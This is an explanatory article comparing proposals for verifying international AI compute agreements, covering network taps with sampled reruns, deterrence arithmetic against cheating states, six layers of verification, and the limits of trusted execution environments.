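*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) abandons the search for a chip that both sides can trust. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the working paper in June. Cankaya points out that there is no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no hidden vulnerabilities, and that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build jointly trusted electronics with very little success.

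In the proposed system, each side relies on its own equipment and checks the other's:

1. Passive splitters in the optical cables copy all traffic that enters or leaves a group of AI servers to a device that the inspectorate trusts.
2. The device hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes abroad. The host stores the traffic and receives a copy of the device's output, so it can check that nothing else is leaving.
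3. Later, the inspectorate chooses some hashes at random, and the host has to produce the matching traffic in a secure room at its own data centre.
4. Computers from each side check that the declared work really produces this traffic, and only a brief result leaves the room.

For example, the host declares that a group of servers spent Tuesday answering users' questions with an approved model. The inspectorate picks the hash 318, and the host produces a question and answer that have that hash. Both sides then run the approved model on the question. If the model gives a different answer, the host's declaration was false. The test works only if a rerun gives exactly the same result, so the host has to record details such as how many requests the chip was processing at once.

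The inspectorate would only need to check a random sample of the answers. If it reran 3,000 requests and found no mismatches, it could be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the declarations were false, however many requests the data centre handled.

A stolen VCEK or PCK is useless against this system, because the inspectorate doesn't rely on the host's chips to report what they compute. But the inspectorate's device also signs its hashes, and it stands in the host's building. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon make such a device fully secure against a state, and so assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch it continuously. If each group had 250 GPUs, a cluster of 10,000 would have only 40 boundaries to guard, compared with 1,250 servers. This applies when the cluster is answering users' requests. For a large training run, the boundary might have to surround the whole cluster,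 or the splitters would have to copy the much heavier traffic between groups.

Cankaya doesn't expect the system to stop every attack. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell studied an opponent who is willing to cheat but wants to avoid being caught. Cankaya applies the idea to states, which will refrain from cheating if

P × C > G

Here P is the chance of detection, C is what the cheat loses if caught, and G is the expected gain.

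Suppose that hiding a large training run is worth $2 billion to the host, and that exposure would cost it $10 billion in sanctions and lost trade. The host should refrain if the chance of exposure is above 20%. To falsify the logs of 1,000 servers with stolen keys, its technicians must visit each server. If each visit has a 0.05% chance of exposing the scheme, independently of the others, the total chance of exposure is 1 − 0.9995^1,000, or 39%. The expected loss is then $3.9 billion, which exceeds the $2 billion gain. For a project on 12 servers, the chance of exposure is only 0.6% and the expected loss is $60 million, so a host that hoped to gain more than that would go ahead.

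A real inspectorate would have only rough estimates of these numbers, and the host can influence them. Cankaya notes that a host can secretly rehearse its attacks on copies of the equipment, which lowers P. It may also be able to blame a mismatch on a malfunction, which lowers its expected penalty. If the host in the example could explain away three out of four exposures, its expected loss would fall to about $1 billion and cheating would again be profitable. The parties would therefore have to learn beforehand which faults occur without cheating, and agree on how to investigate the rest.

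Much of the system doesn't exist yet, and *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account that Cankaya reviewed in draft, stresses that many parts still need extensive work. A host might smuggle data past the splitters by radio or through the power lines, so the design needs jamming and electrical filters. The splitters also reveal nothing about data centres unknown to the inspectorate. Cankaya leaves that problem to other methods, as does *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a related proposal for collecting evidence of what a cluster has computed.

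### One layer among six

Baker and colleagues would use attestation but not rely on it alone. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check an agreement by itself if fully developed.

| Layer | Source of evidence | What a host could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the chip's work | Stolen keys and forged measurements |
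| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Encryption, or links without a tap |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Imprecise readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who decide to report a violation | A small and loyal team |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff say | Staff who lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Good counterintelligence |

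Different layers of verification can detect different parts of a false report. In the earlier example, a host signed a log of 40 GPU-hours for a job that took 640. At 700 watts per GPU, the missing 600 GPU-hours would have used 420 kilowatt-hours, which a power meter would record. If the host falsified only the description of the job, the data passing between the chips might not match it. The stolen key would not help the host evade either check. Baker and colleagues add that attacking the technical layers requires people, any of whom might reveal the attack.

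They call the layers "largely independent", but this is doubtful when the host is a state. A state that controls who enters the server hall can have its technicians work unobserved on the chips, taps and sensors. Whistleblower programmes and interviews can fail if staff are loyal or frightened, though Baker and colleagues propose regular private contact between staff and inspectors to make intimidation harder. National intelligence seems the most independent layer, because it doesn't need the host's cooperation.

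Shared weaknesses can cancel most of the benefit of adding layers. If three layers each miss a hidden training run 30% of the time and fail independently, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if 20 of those 30 percentage points come from a shared cause, such as guards who let technicians tamper with everything at once, all three miss the run at least 20% of the time. A fourth layer that depended on the same guards would hardly help.

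Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could bypass the technical layers of verification until much more research is done. Flaws in the silicon could also be expensive to correct. They estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 processors at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but they may weaken as AI takes over more of the work. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and a future secret project might need far fewer.

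In a June 2026 essay for a MIRI fellowship, Gloria Z calls extracting keys from the memory bus "relatively low-hanging fruit" in a treaty setting, but still defends TEEs. Companies such as Apple, Google and WhatsApp are using them to build private AI services, so they have a commercial reason to pay for some of the security work that an inspectorate needs. TEEs could also protect the public's privacy, because an inspectorate could confirm, without reading any conversations, that approved software handles all of them.

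Gloria Z argues in an essay that the security flaws are numerous but fixable. So far, manufacturers have been better at fixing flaws that allow software attacks than those that allow physical ones, and DDRop appeared three months after the essay. Gloria Z also concedes that a company gains little by making a commercial product robust against a hostile state.

Even a perfect TEE reports on only one virtual machine, and the host can start another next to it. Gloria Z calculates that 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could perform 10^24 operations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. An inspectorate would therefore have to account for all of a cluster's computing power, and Gloria Z knows of no settled way to do that.

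### Guards, time and manufacturers

The proposals differ mainly on who has to watch the hardware, how soon the system could work, and whose chips the verifier must trust.

| Approach | Who watches the hardware | Estimated or intended time | Whom the verifier trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG built into AI chips | Mostly the enclosure itself | 3.7 to 7.9 years | A joint design, or its own bloc's processor |
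| Tamper-evident chips | Visiting inspectors | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread | The chip's manufacturer |
| Taps and reruns | Cameras, sensors or guards, all the time | Weeks or months, as a goal | Its own suppliers |
| Six layers | Depends on the layer | Soon for interviews, years for new chips | Depends on the layer |

For the servers now in use, the attacks strengthen the case for permanent guards from both sides, since inspectors who visit only occasionally will probably miss the theft of a key. The host may object to having foreigners next to its most valuable AI systems all year. An enclosure that could safely be left unattended would remove that objection, so it is worth continuing to develop one even if today's versions fail.

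States that signed an agreement next year couldn't wait for new chips. They would have to begin with interviews, whistleblowers, power meters and whatever taps engineers could install, and accept that a careful host might hide a small project. Waiting to require new chip features is also risky, according to Ansari, because states can realistically require them in every AI chip only while a few companies make nearly all of the chips. That leverage fades by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one.

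The dispute about manufacturers is the hardest to settle with better engineering. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), written for blockchain users, points out that an honest manufacturer isn't enough, because users must also trust the physical chip and everyone who can touch it. Gloria Z hopes that open chip designs will reduce the need for this trust, but calls manufacturers' control over keys the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept. If a government ordered a manufacturer to certify a false key, the inspectorate might still detect undeclared work on the server with its own taps and power meters.
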